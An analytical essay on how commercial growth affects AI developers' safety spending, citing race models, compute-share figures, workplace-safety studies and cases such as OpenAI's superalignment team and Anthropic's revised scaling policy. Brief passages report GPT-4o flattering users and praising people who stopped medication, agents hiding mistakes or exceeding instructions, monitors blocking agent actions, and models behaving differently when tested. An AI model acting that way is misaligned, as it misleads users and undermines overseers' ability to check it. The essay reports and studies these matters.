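A firm with no competitors may still take large risks to grow. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms keep improving their technology until they decide to stop for good. Better technology brings higher profits, but continued development may cause a disaster that ends all profits. A monopolist continues as long as further work raises its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster it adds. For example, it continues if another month's work would raise all future profits by 3% and carries a 2% chance of disaster. It stops too late for everybody else because the only loss it considers is that of its own profits.

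Growth by itself leads to that stopping point, and competing firms always go at least as far. How much further they go depends on how quickly they can see each other stop. If they can see it immediately, the race ends no later than the point where a firm would stop if it believed its rival was standing still. If they find out slowly enough, they may never stop, although each would prefer that both did. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the delay between developing a capability inside a company and releasing it. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival notices, and the more it gains by breaking an agreement to slow down.

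Fudenberg and Koh begin with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

Growth can also make firms race when they might otherwise have waited. In the example from Choi and colleagues' model where the early firm keeps 70% of the market, both firms could wait if they trusted each other, because a head start is worth $144 million and a firm expects to lose $200 million by releasing an untested product. If the market will be 50% larger in the second period, the head start is worth $216 million, and both firms release early whatever they believe about each other.

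Market growth would not change when a lone firm with a perfect safety test releases its product, because the firm will have the whole larger market whether it releases now or later. If the test catches only 80% of unsafe products, the same growth would make the firm release immediately. Its damages grow with the market, so it would rather discover a flaw while the market is small.

Having more at stake can stop rivals from racing, just as it led the firm in the first example to spend more on safety. If an early firm keeps 80% of the market but an unsafe product costs it $7 billion instead of $5 billion, both firms wait. If an early firm keeps only half the market once its rival arrives, and tests are perfect, neither firm has a reason to hurry, however fast the market grows.

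## Which safety work does growth pay for, and how much is spent?

Some safety work earns money because customers will pay for AI that makes fewer mistakes, though race models mostly treat safety as something that slows a developer down. If an insurer uses an AI agent to handle a million claims a year and each mistake costs $200, cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% saves $2 million a year, so the insurer should be willing to pay up to that much more for the better agent. A developer that sells to many insurers can also spread the cost of the improvement over all of them.

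### Why customers pay for safety

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies an argument from older research on product safety to AI. Customers who know a product is dangerous will refuse to buy it or pay less for it. Accidents hurt the seller's reputation and can bring lawsuits and new regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years therefore has reason to make its products safe, even if it cares only about profit. Its employees and investors may also care about other people, which usually strengthens the case for safety work.

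The best-known AI example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Safety researchers helped develop the method to get AI systems to do what people intend. In 2022 OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model). InstructGPT also made up facts less often and produced somewhat less toxic text. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way and released it in November 2022, so a method from safety research helped create the company's most successful product.

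Training on human feedback makes AI models easier to sell because the people who rate the answers want much the same things as customers. For the same reason, this training works less well when users can't tell a good answer from a bad one. It then rewards answers that only sound right.

Askell and her co-authors see the same weakness in the market as a whole. Passengers can't judge the safety of an aircraft's software, and customers will find a large neural network at least as hard to judge. Accidents could show them which models are dangerous, but only after somebody has been hurt. Customers who can't tell which models are safe won't pay extra for them.

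### How a market for safety data works

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out who pays for safety when a developer sells its model to other businesses. In one example, several competing travel agencies use the same provider's model to answer customers' questions. The model lowers their costs but sometimes makes a damaging mistake, such as giving unqualified legal advice to a customer who wants to cancel a booking. The agency, not the provider, then faces fines or a worse reputation.

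Both can make mistakes rarer by collecting more data for safety training. The provider's data improves the chatbot at every agency. An agency's data improves only its own chatbot, but suits its work better. Everyone maximises profit, and events follow a fixed order:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over its fee.
3. Each agency decides how much data to add.
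4. The agencies compete for travellers.

More data always helps in the model, but each extra example helps less than the one before. If an agency has k examples, accidents cost it Z/kᵝ in profit, where Z is the loss with a single unit of data and β measures how quickly the chatbot learns. If each unit of data costs λ, the agency minimises Z/kᵝ + λk, so it collects

k = (βZ/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

Suppose β is 1, Z is $100 million and a thousand examples cost $10,000, with examples counted in thousands. The agency then collects 100,000 examples for $1 million, and the remaining accidents cost it another $1 million.

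Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would be best for their combined profits. Suppose four agencies offer services that are close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). By Tsoy's formulas, 67 cents of every dollar an agency gains from a safer chatbot comes out of its rivals' profits, because the agency can undercut them and take their customers. If the four agencies decided together, they would not count those 67 cents as a gain, and each would collect only 58,000 examples.

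Travellers gain from the competition as buyers, and counting that gain raises the best number of examples to 95,000, close to what the agencies choose by themselves. That figure leaves out any harm that accidents do to travellers, so the extra safety may well be worth having. But competition also makes each agency smaller. If ten agencies shared the same market, each would collect only about 73,000 examples, because it would spread the cost over fewer sales.

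The provider's position is different because it gets only part of what its work is worth. Suppose it could spend $25,000 to produce a batch of data that would save each of the four agencies $10,000 in data collection, or $40,000 in all. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and the agencies pay a flat subscription, the provider can raise each fee by $5,000. The extra $20,000 wouldn't cover the cost of the batch, so the provider doesn't produce it.

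The agencies would gain by paying the provider more, but each negotiates separately and only after the provider has spent its money. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem. The problem is worse if agencies pay by use, as most of Anthropic's business customers do. A charge on each use raises an agency's cost per sale, so the agency sells less and becomes less competitive. In the example, every dollar the provider collects this way costs the agency $1.36 in profit, and the provider earns only about $14,700 from the batch.

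Growth helps solve the provider's problem. With six agencies instead of four, a flat subscription would bring in $30,000 while the batch would still cost $25,000, so the provider would produce it. This is the clearest theoretical case for growth paying for safety, since one improvement to a model serves every customer who uses it.

More data from the provider doesn't always make the chatbots safer, though. If the provider's data replaces 40,000 of the 100,000 examples an agency would otherwise collect, the agency collects the other 60,000 and its chatbot is as safe as before. The provider's underinvestment then wastes money without causing more accidents. The provider raises the final level of safety only if it does more than the agencies would have done themselves. The agencies then stop collecting data. With the figures used here, the provider would do more than is best for the industry's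 profits but less than is best once travellers' gains are counted too. Customers who can't train the model themselves depend on the provider from the start.

The model has only one provider, whereas real developers compete for customers. It also assumes that the agencies are alike and that none of them can use AI to drive the others out of business. Most importantly, it leaves out catastrophic risk, because it covers only errors that happen often enough for an agency to learn what they cost.

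### Who gains from the work?

A developer profits from safety work only if the resulting extra sales, higher prices or avoided losses are worth more to it than the work costs. If a project costs $10 million and prevents $100 million of harm, the developer must recover more than 10% of the benefit to make a profit. The share it recovers depends mostly on who would have been harmed.

Of all safety work, reliability has the strongest private demand, because customers suffer the harm when a product fails and can often measure it. A company whose coding agent deletes a database knows what the repair cost and can switch to another developer the next day. Developers also want reliable agents for their own use. In August 2026, Anthropic's monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed finished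 work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). These agents work on Anthropic's own systems, so many of their mistakes would harm the company even if it had no customers.

Protecting users is harder to sell, because users may not notice the harm or may enjoy what causes it. A lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot all night won't ask for a version that ends the conversation. Parents might, but they often don't choose the product. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, announced new safety features after families sued it over their children's deaths. Much of the pressure to protect users comes from courts and newspapers, which usually act after somebody has been hurt.

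Customers have even less reason to pay for preventing harm to outsiders, and some will pay for a product that doesn't prevent it. When people used xAI's Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women in the winter of 2025–26, the users got what they wanted and the harm fell on women who weren't the customers. xAI restricted the feature after California's attorney general opened an investigation. Askell and colleagues use the example of a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens that might have had faulty brakes. The buyers had some reason to pay for better brakes because they were in the cars, but the brakes also protected pedestrians, who had paid nothing. When AI is misused, the buyer is often not one of the people at risk. A safeguard against fraud makes the product worse for criminals, and for honest customers too if it also refuses harmless requests.

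Research on catastrophic risk has the least private demand. Customers can't tell which developer made a disaster less likely, and a developer can't lose more than it is worth, however much harm it does. If a developer publishes its findings, rivals can use them without paying. Each developer is therefore tempted to leave the work to others.

Some of this research pays for itself. Methods for detecting deception already have a market, because an agent that hides its mistakes or exceeds its instructions is a nuisance in an insurance office. The same behavior might be a catastrophe in a more capable system. But customers want such failures to be rare and don't necessarily need to understand them. An insurer may be satisfied once an agent misleads it in only one task out of 100,000. Customers therefore stop paying before anyone has answered the questions that a researcher worried about losing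 control of AI would ask, such as what those rare cases have in common and whether a more capable agent would be better at choosing when to deceive.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI made the most specific public promise any developer had made about safety spending. It set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves, and promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike led the team.

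Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* reported a few days later, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team had never come close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI didn't publish figures that would confirm or refute these claims.

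The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The power of OpenAI's data centres grew about ninefold in 2024 and 2025, so a fifth of the earlier amount would have been about 2% of what the company had by the end of 2025. The wording didn't make clear whether the team would have the 20% throughout the four years or receive it in instalments.

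A growing developer can therefore keep a promise to spend a fixed amount on safety while the share it spends falls by 90%. A promise of a fixed share would grow with the company, but it would take more chips each year that could otherwise earn money or train the next model.

### What Anthropic spends

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-led research used about 12%.

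The estimate appeared in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that developers regularly disclose such figures. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations enough access to check them. The estimate covers a single week and relies on staff's best efforts to label their computing jobs.

Anthropic reasonably warns that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so safety's share of compute doesn't measure the company's total effort on it. Ten people reading transcripts for signs of deception may use very little compute, while one training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips. The share of staff who work on safety could be much higher than 6%.

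Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If the July share held all quarter and research took between half and all of that spending, safety compute cost roughly $300 million to $600 million, or about 2% to 3.5% of revenue.

These sums are the best evidence that growth pays for safety. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute for all purposes in 2023. Even on the low estimate, it now spends more than that every six months on compute for safety alone. No grant or donation to AI safety research has come near this amount. Anthropic couldn't have paid it without its customers and the investors they attracted.

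But compute for other research has also grown enormously. If safety problems stayed the same size while the budget grew, $600 million would buy far more protection than a few million did in 2023. If each generation of models brings harder problems, a developer might need to devote a rising share to safety just to keep the risk constant. In 2024 a group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is far lower, although it is a share of compute, not of a research budget.

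### Staff, papers and grades

Figures on safety staff are scarcer and mostly come from former employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that about 30 people at the company had worked on the safety of highly capable future AI, and that about 16 remained. The count excludes staff who worked on present-day harms such as fraud or abusive content, and some of the researchers who left went on to do safety work elsewhere.

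Published papers give some idea of which safety work developers choose. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found 80 relevant papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. It also considered whether each line of research would improve the companies' products, reputation or dealings with regulators. Three areas had few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives: deliberately creating misaligned models to study, making interactions between many AI systems safe, and designing AI to be safe from the outset. This fits the idea that developers do less safety work where customers have less reason to want it. But companies may keep some research secret for good reasons, such as to avoid helping attackers, and they have since published more on misaligned models.

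The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, has outside experts grade developers in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe, the area where private demand is weakest. Because the experts graded policies, practices and disclosures, a developer that documents its work well can score better than one that spends more and publishes less.

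Company accounts don't show how much is spent on safety either. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, with no category for safety, and it couldn't separate even staff costs for Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) has begun an annual *Public Benefit Report* on its progress towards five goals, the first of which is to solve the technical problems of AI safety. Measuring progress is useful, but it doesn't show spending, because a company can make progress with little money or spend a lot without making any.

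### Should customers or research give up the compute?

A developer that spends more compute on safety has to take it from another use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. It starts from the 18-month scenario in Gan's race model, keeping the compute shares and the 75% chance of catastrophe but replacing the three competitors with one developer and a regulator.

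The regulator wants to lower the chance of catastrophe without making customers lose more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. If all the extra compute for safety comes from customers' share, safety's share can rise from 5% to 14.8%, which lowers the chance to 58%. For the same loss to customers, the chance falls to 52% if safety gets about 26% of compute during the first 30% of the progress in capability and 5% after that. Early safety work helps more because what researchers learn then protects against every later danger, and customers lose less by giving up compute while the models are still weaker.

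Taking compute from research also slows progress. Starting from the 14.8% allocation, each percentage point moved from research to safety delays the end of the scenario by 0.11 months, or about three days. Safety research can then advance further before each new level of capability is reached, so a point taken from research reduces the hazard 25% more than a point taken from customers.

But slower research also hurts customers, because better models reach them later. They may also wait longer for more compute, since the chips used for capability research could go to them once that research ends. If customers can use all those chips at once, they lose 68% more when a point is taken from research than when it is taken directly from them. Taking it from research produces more safety, but not enough to make up for the larger loss, so it is better to take it from customers. If the chips can't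 serve customers, they lose 6% less when the point is taken from research, which also produces more safety, so research is the better source.

The answer also depends on how much of the compute research has. Taking one percentage point away slows research more when its share is 50% than when it is 70%. In the paper's calculations, once research has more than about 64% of the compute, taking from research sacrifices less than taking from customers, whatever customers could do with the chips later.

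Anthropic appears to be above that level. At least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers, up from at least 62% in 2025. The paper concludes that extra safety compute at Anthropic should come from slowing capability research, not from customers who already want more compute than they can get. But the 73% also includes free users, Anthropic's internal use of its models and some safety work. If those uses make up more than 9 of the 73 points, capability research is below 64% and the conclusion could change.

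The paper measures services instead of revenue, so it doesn't show how either choice would affect a developer's finances. Cutting customers' share from 45% to 35.2% gives them 22% less compute, but a developer that charges by use might lose much less than 22% of its revenue. The paper cites estimates that a 1% rise in price reduces the use of language models by slightly more than 1%. If the figure is 1.1% and every developer makes the same cut, prices rise enough that revenue falls by about 2%. A developer that cuts alone would lose much more, because its customers could go to a rival.

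The regulator would need to know how a developer divides its compute, and developers don't publish enough to show it. Anthropic plans its compute as a single pool and doesn't assess it by task. The only estimate of safety's share at Anthropic covers one week in July, so outsiders can't tell whether the share has risen or fallen as the company has grown. No comparable estimate is public for OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI. Developers also don't publish what they pay their safety staff or how much revenue they give up by delaying a release, and they have no common definition of safety work. A company that counts training models not to make up facts as safety will report a larger share than one that does the same work but counts that training as product development.

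## Is there evidence that growth pressure makes firms less safe?

AI developers publish so little about their safety spending that nobody has measured whether it falls when pressure to grow rises. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 noted a lack of direct studies and relied on economic theory and the early years of commercial aviation, when airlines with thin profit margins sometimes cut corners on safety procedures. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) again argued mainly from incentives. They expect companies to spend too little on preventing harm that affects many people slightly, arrives late or is hard to trace to its source. They also warn that a developer that delays a model for more tests may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Several developers have adopted similar voluntary safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues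 found little evidence about how well these work in the long run.

Experts' opinions can't replace the missing evidence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts on a list of risks that included competition between developers. One argued that developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power station, because it would provoke a backlash from the public and regulators. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show how developers behave.

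Other industries have much better safety data. Many American employers have to log injuries, and airline crashes are public knowledge, so economists can compare a company's safety with its finances. Their studies cover several kinds of pressure, with differing effects. A firm may be short of money, close to a profit forecast that its investors are watching, or struggling to fill all its orders.

### Firms short of money

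In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched injury records from about 25,000 American workplaces between 2002 and 2009 with the financial accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. They thought a company short of money might cut safety spending early, because its benefits come slowly and are hard to measure.

One study found that when a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by 22 percentage points (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. Injuries that kept somebody off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%. At the average injury rate, a workplace of average size in the study (353 employees) had about 15 injuries a year, so the additional debt was associated with slightly less than one extra injury. The effect is modest, but it is larger than earlier estimates of how much injuries change when a workplace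 unionises or when inspectors fine it.

Debt may not be the cause. Bad managers may borrow too much and also neglect safety, and a fast-growing company may need loans while it employs many inexperienced people. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 the US government let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
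- In 2007 and 2008 lenders stopped lending, which hurt companies whose loans happened to fall due at that time.
- Swings in the oil price changed how much money oil companies could spend on their other businesses.

In each case, Cohn and Wardlaw compared the affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. The results imply that raising a company's cash flow by one standard deviation lowers its injury rate by 8–12%. The oil comparison is weak because it covers only 150 workplaces at 19 companies. Cohn and Wardlaw also don't claim to have ruled out every other cause, but the three events affected largely different companies, so something else is unlikely to have produced the same pattern in all three.

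Customers also seem to be less safe when a company is short of money. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt or a higher risk of financial failure had more frequent and more serious product recalls. Companies with more debt due at the start of the financial crisis also became more likely to recall products. Recalls are a less reliable measure than injuries, because they depend on a company admitting a defect as well as making one. However, a company short of money has a reason to avoid the expense of a recall, so recall data probably understate the effect.

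Lenders can add to the pressure directly. A loan contract usually sets conditions, such as a limit on the borrower's debt, and a lender gains power over a company that breaks one. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that employees were less safe after lenders used this power, and attributed the change to pressure to cut costs.

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. When an airline's operating margin (its operating profit as a share of revenue) was 7.6 percentage points higher, it had 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The effect was larger when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, so the link is unlikely to exist simply because better-managed airlines were both more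 profitable and safer.

The effect was strongest at the smaller airlines in the study. At the largest, profits made no clear difference to accidents, perhaps because regulators inspected them more strictly or because they could raise money more easily. *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose, 1987) found no decline in safety after the US government increased competition by ending its control of fares and routes in 1978. But the government still regulated safety, so this finding applies to price competition between airlines that had to meet safety rules.

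### Firms close to a profit target

A company with plenty of money may still neglect safety if its investors expect a particular profit. Suppose analysts forecast earnings of $1.00 a share and a company with 100 million shares is on track to earn $0.99. It could make up the missing $1 million by postponing maintenance or training until next year.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined injury records from the American workplace safety regulator. They found significantly more injuries at companies that just met or barely beat analysts' forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Ozel has put the difference at 10–15%. At the companies with more injuries, employees had heavier workloads and managers had made unusually large cuts to spending that they could postpone.

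The method classifies companies as under pressure based on whether they hit the forecast, so it gets some wrong. It counts a company that overworked its employees but still missed the forecast as free of pressure, and a company that hit the forecast by luck as having strained to reach it. Both errors would make the effect look smaller.

Airlines show a similar pattern. According to Brigham Young University, its researcher Madsen examined 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its goal. Each 10% by which profits missed or exceeded the goal was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. This agrees with Caskey and Ozel but is hard to reconcile with Rose's results, because an airline far below its goal should have less money for safety and therefore more accidents. The two airline studies don't strictly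 contradict each other, since they cover different periods and Madsen measured distance from a profit goal while Rose measured profit itself, but they suggest inspecting different airlines.

Profit targets also affect people outside the company. In *Gone with the wind*, Liu, Shen and colleagues studied sulphur dioxide emissions from Chinese factories between 2003 and 2012. They found that companies under pressure to meet earnings forecasts emitted more for each unit of output, especially where monitoring and enforcement were weak. Smith School of Business' *Cooking the Books, Cooking the Planet* puts the average difference at 0.26 kilograms for every 1,000 yuan of output. Most of the harm from this pollution is an externality, like the harm from a misused AI model.

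### Firms with booming sales

A company whose sales are booming usually has more money for safety, but it also loses more when it stops work to make something safer. A mine that produces 10 tonnes of copper an hour loses $60,000 of output if it stops for an hour of repairs when copper sells for $6,000 a tonne, and $90,000 when copper sells for $9,000.

In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of having more cash from the effect of a higher cost of stopping work in American metal mines, using changes in world metal prices that no single mine could control. When the price of a mine's metal rose, injuries increased substantially and the mine broke more safety rules. When an event increased only a mine's cash, injuries fell. Extra cash therefore made mines safer, but during a boom the higher cost of stopping work outweighed that benefit.

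This mining study is the closest real example of the trade-off in the earlier single-firm model, where growth made each dollar of safety more expensive but also gave the firm more to lose. In the mines, growth made safety worse overall. The study also helps explain why the evidence on growth looks contradictory. In Cohn and Wardlaw's oil comparison, companies' other businesses received more cash but their products did not become more valuable, and injuries in those businesses fell.

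The mining study concerns short-term changes in price, and a mine can't train new miners or install better equipment in a few weeks. A company that grows at a steady, predictable rate could hire safety staff in advance, so gradual growth may have a weaker or even opposite effect on safety.

### Does a stock market listing help?

Claire Liang, who studied workplace injuries at listed and private companies, told Georgetown McDonough's *Office Hours* that being listed could plausibly make a company more or less safe. Listed companies are under more pressure to produce profit and growth, but they can raise money more easily and more people watch them.

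*Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (2022) found fewer injuries at listed companies than at comparable private ones, though the difference in the raw averages is small. Its appendix gives 7.9 injuries per 100 employees at listed companies and 8.4 at private ones. For injuries serious enough to cause time off or a change of duties, the figures are 4.9 and 5.0.

Scrutiny appears to explain at least part of the difference. Newspapers wrote more about safety problems at listed companies, and regulators were more likely to inspect those companies unscheduled and imposed larger penalties on them. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones. Companies don't list at random, so other differences between listed and private companies could affect the simple comparison, but they wouldn't easily explain the larger rise in injuries after newspapers closed.

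Stock analysts also seem to have both effects. Their forecasts give managers a target to reach, but they ask questions and notice problems. Jing, Keasey and colleagues (2023) found in *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Environmental Policies* that companies released more toxic pollution after the number of analysts following them fell.

### A race between volunteers

Only one experiment here concerns an AI race, and its participants played a simple game for small sums. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through a website for paid research volunteers, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company racing against one other company.

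In every round, each player chose to develop their technology safely or unsafely. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. If both chose safely, they earned 1 point each that round, and if both chose unsafely, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, averaging nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

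Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, in which they lost everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafely in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The rules imply these average earnings, in points, for a player in a race of exactly nine rounds:

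| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe choice against a player who is always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

A single unsafe choice was enough to beat a player who was always safe, and it added little risk. When the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, pairs who raced throughout did much worse than pairs who stayed safe. When it was 10%, the pairs who raced did slightly better.

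Players chose the unsafe option 58% of the time after the first round. The share was 56% both in the group with a maximum risk of 60% and in the group with a maximum risk of 90%. It was 64% in a 10% group that Fernández Domingos and Han added later. Players who picked riskier gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose the unsafe option. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the results supported neither prediction.

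They then looked for other patterns and found that players tended to copy each other. For a player who had just chosen safely and was level with the opponent, a 50% chance of choosing unsafely after the opponent's safe move would rise to about 65% after an unsafe one. In a second analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others from the start, it would rise to only about 57%, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

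The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices, the finding in the paper's title, is weaker still. The paper plots how often players who were ahead, level and behind chose unsafely, but the only figures it gives for the relationship are statistical estimates. In the most detailed model, after a round in which both players had chosen safely, being one step further ahead lowered a player's chance of an unsafe choice from, say, 58% to 51%. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the model left out what the player had done in the first round. After a round in which the player had chosen unsafely and the other player safely, the same model implies that being further ahead made another unsafe choice slightly more likely. Simpler models that average over all these situations also suggest that being further ahead made unsafe choices more likely.

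The experiment can't show that competition causes unsafe behaviour, because every player had a rival. The unsafe option also gave players 1.4 more points in every round, whatever the opponent did, so some might have chosen it without a race. A better test would include a group with no opponent, or vary the size of the prize. Since a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, the experiment also doesn't show how people behave when the risk falls on someone else.

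The players' copying is a more interesting clue about companies. It resembles the race driven by "fear of missing out" in Choi and colleagues' model, where each firm would wait if it trusted its rival to wait. But the players saw each other's choice after every round. A developer can see when its rival releases a model but usually can't see how thoroughly the rival tested it, so it might respond to carelessness that it only imagines.

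### How well the findings apply to AI

Most of these studies cover industries where the law already requires many safety measures. Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which like AI developers would profit from selling their products sooner, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market forces make safety failures expensive for them. An American airline under financial pressure can cut only the safety spending that regulators don't require. Most of AI developers' risk management is still voluntary, so the same pressure could lead to larger cuts.

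In the studies of profit targets, pressure did more damage where the company paid less of the cost. Injuries rose more in companies where claims had less effect on insurance premiums, and pollution rose more where enforcement was weak.

A firm's financial reason to prevent harm also depends on who suffers it. Injuries to employees cost the firm money, because injured employees miss work and others may demand higher pay for a dangerous job. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's value was 6.1% lower for each standard-deviation increase in its injury rate. Companies short of money had more injuries despite these costs. A developer has even less financial reason to protect strangers, such as the victims of fraud committed with its model. The pollution study is therefore a better guide to such harms than the injury studies, although sulphur dioxide is much easier to measure than fraud.

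AI developers differ from the companies in these studies, and from each other. OpenAI can still cover its losses from its savings, so the research on firms short of money may describe its position in a few years better than its present one. Anthropic has been listed only since November, and its investors will now compare its results with analysts' forecasts every quarter. A listing should bring the benefits of scrutiny only if journalists and regulators can discover safety failures. There is no record of the tests AI developers decide to skip that is comparable to the injury logs inspectors can request from American factories.

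The mining study is the most relevant to Anthropic because the company is growing rapidly. The mechanism carries over to AI because a delayed release loses a developer more revenue when customers are eager to buy. It applies best to work that delays or stops sales, such as testing before release or withdrawing a faulty model. Research on deception in AI doesn't stop the company from selling its existing models, so a boom could fund more of that research while leaving less time for testing.

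The effect of growth pressure on safety is hardest to establish for catastrophes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 contract workers. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision not to replace a worn valve, and linked that decision to pressure to cut costs. One case can't show how often such pressure leads to disaster. Injury rates can't show this either, because a company can prevent most falls and cuts while neglecting equipment whose failure could cause an explosion.

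Economists can't repeat Rose's study for AI disasters. Even with about 980 accidents, Rose's estimate was fairly imprecise. Detecting a 7.4% difference in accident rates between two equally large groups of companies at the usual significance level would take about 1,300 accidents in each group. Waiting for that many serious AI accidents would be unacceptable, and there are only a few frontier developers to compare.

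Researchers could instead measure what developers do before an accident happens, such as how long they test each model, how many known flaws remain at release and what share of compute goes to safety. They could then check whether these figures change in quarters when a developer is close to missing its revenue target. Test results would be less useful because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may behave differently, according to Bengio and colleagues. Developers rarely publish the other figures, so for now most of the direct evidence about them comes from individual decisions that became public.

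## What have AI companies done when growth and safety conflicted?

Since April 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have several times had to choose in public between growing faster and being more careful. To judge such a choice, it helps to ask how much growth was at stake, what harm the company could prevent, what it did, and what else could explain its decision.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. The new version praised almost anything. Users posted conversations in which it praised absurd business ideas and congratulated people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

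In May, OpenAI explained how it had come to release the update. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company's automated tests looked good, and users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery, so their impressions were the only evidence of a problem. The company released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

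The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that people in a trial were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily if they had a new version of it, so releasing that version could help growth. Users in mental distress were most at risk, because a chatbot can harm them by agreeing with their delusions.

This could have been an ordinary mistake, because the testers' doubts were vague and OpenAI withdrew the version within days even though users liked it, though public ridicule made it hard to keep. But OpenAI had precise measures of whether people liked an answer and no measure of whether flattery harmed them, so it was more likely to err towards pleasing users than towards protecting them. Growth pressure can reduce safety by shaping what a company measures, without anybody deciding to take a risk. OpenAI later promised to block releases over such problems even when it couldn't measure them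 well.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it not to train models above certain capability levels until it had adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company replaced this commitment with a weaker one. According to *Time*, Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders believe both that it is leading the AI race and that the risk of a catastrophe is significant. It also promised regular public reports on risk and said it would match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

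Anthropic stood to lose a lot of growth from a pause. It had just raised $30 billion from investors, and its customers were paying for models that improved every few months. The old commitment covered the models most likely to help someone cause mass deaths or to escape human control.

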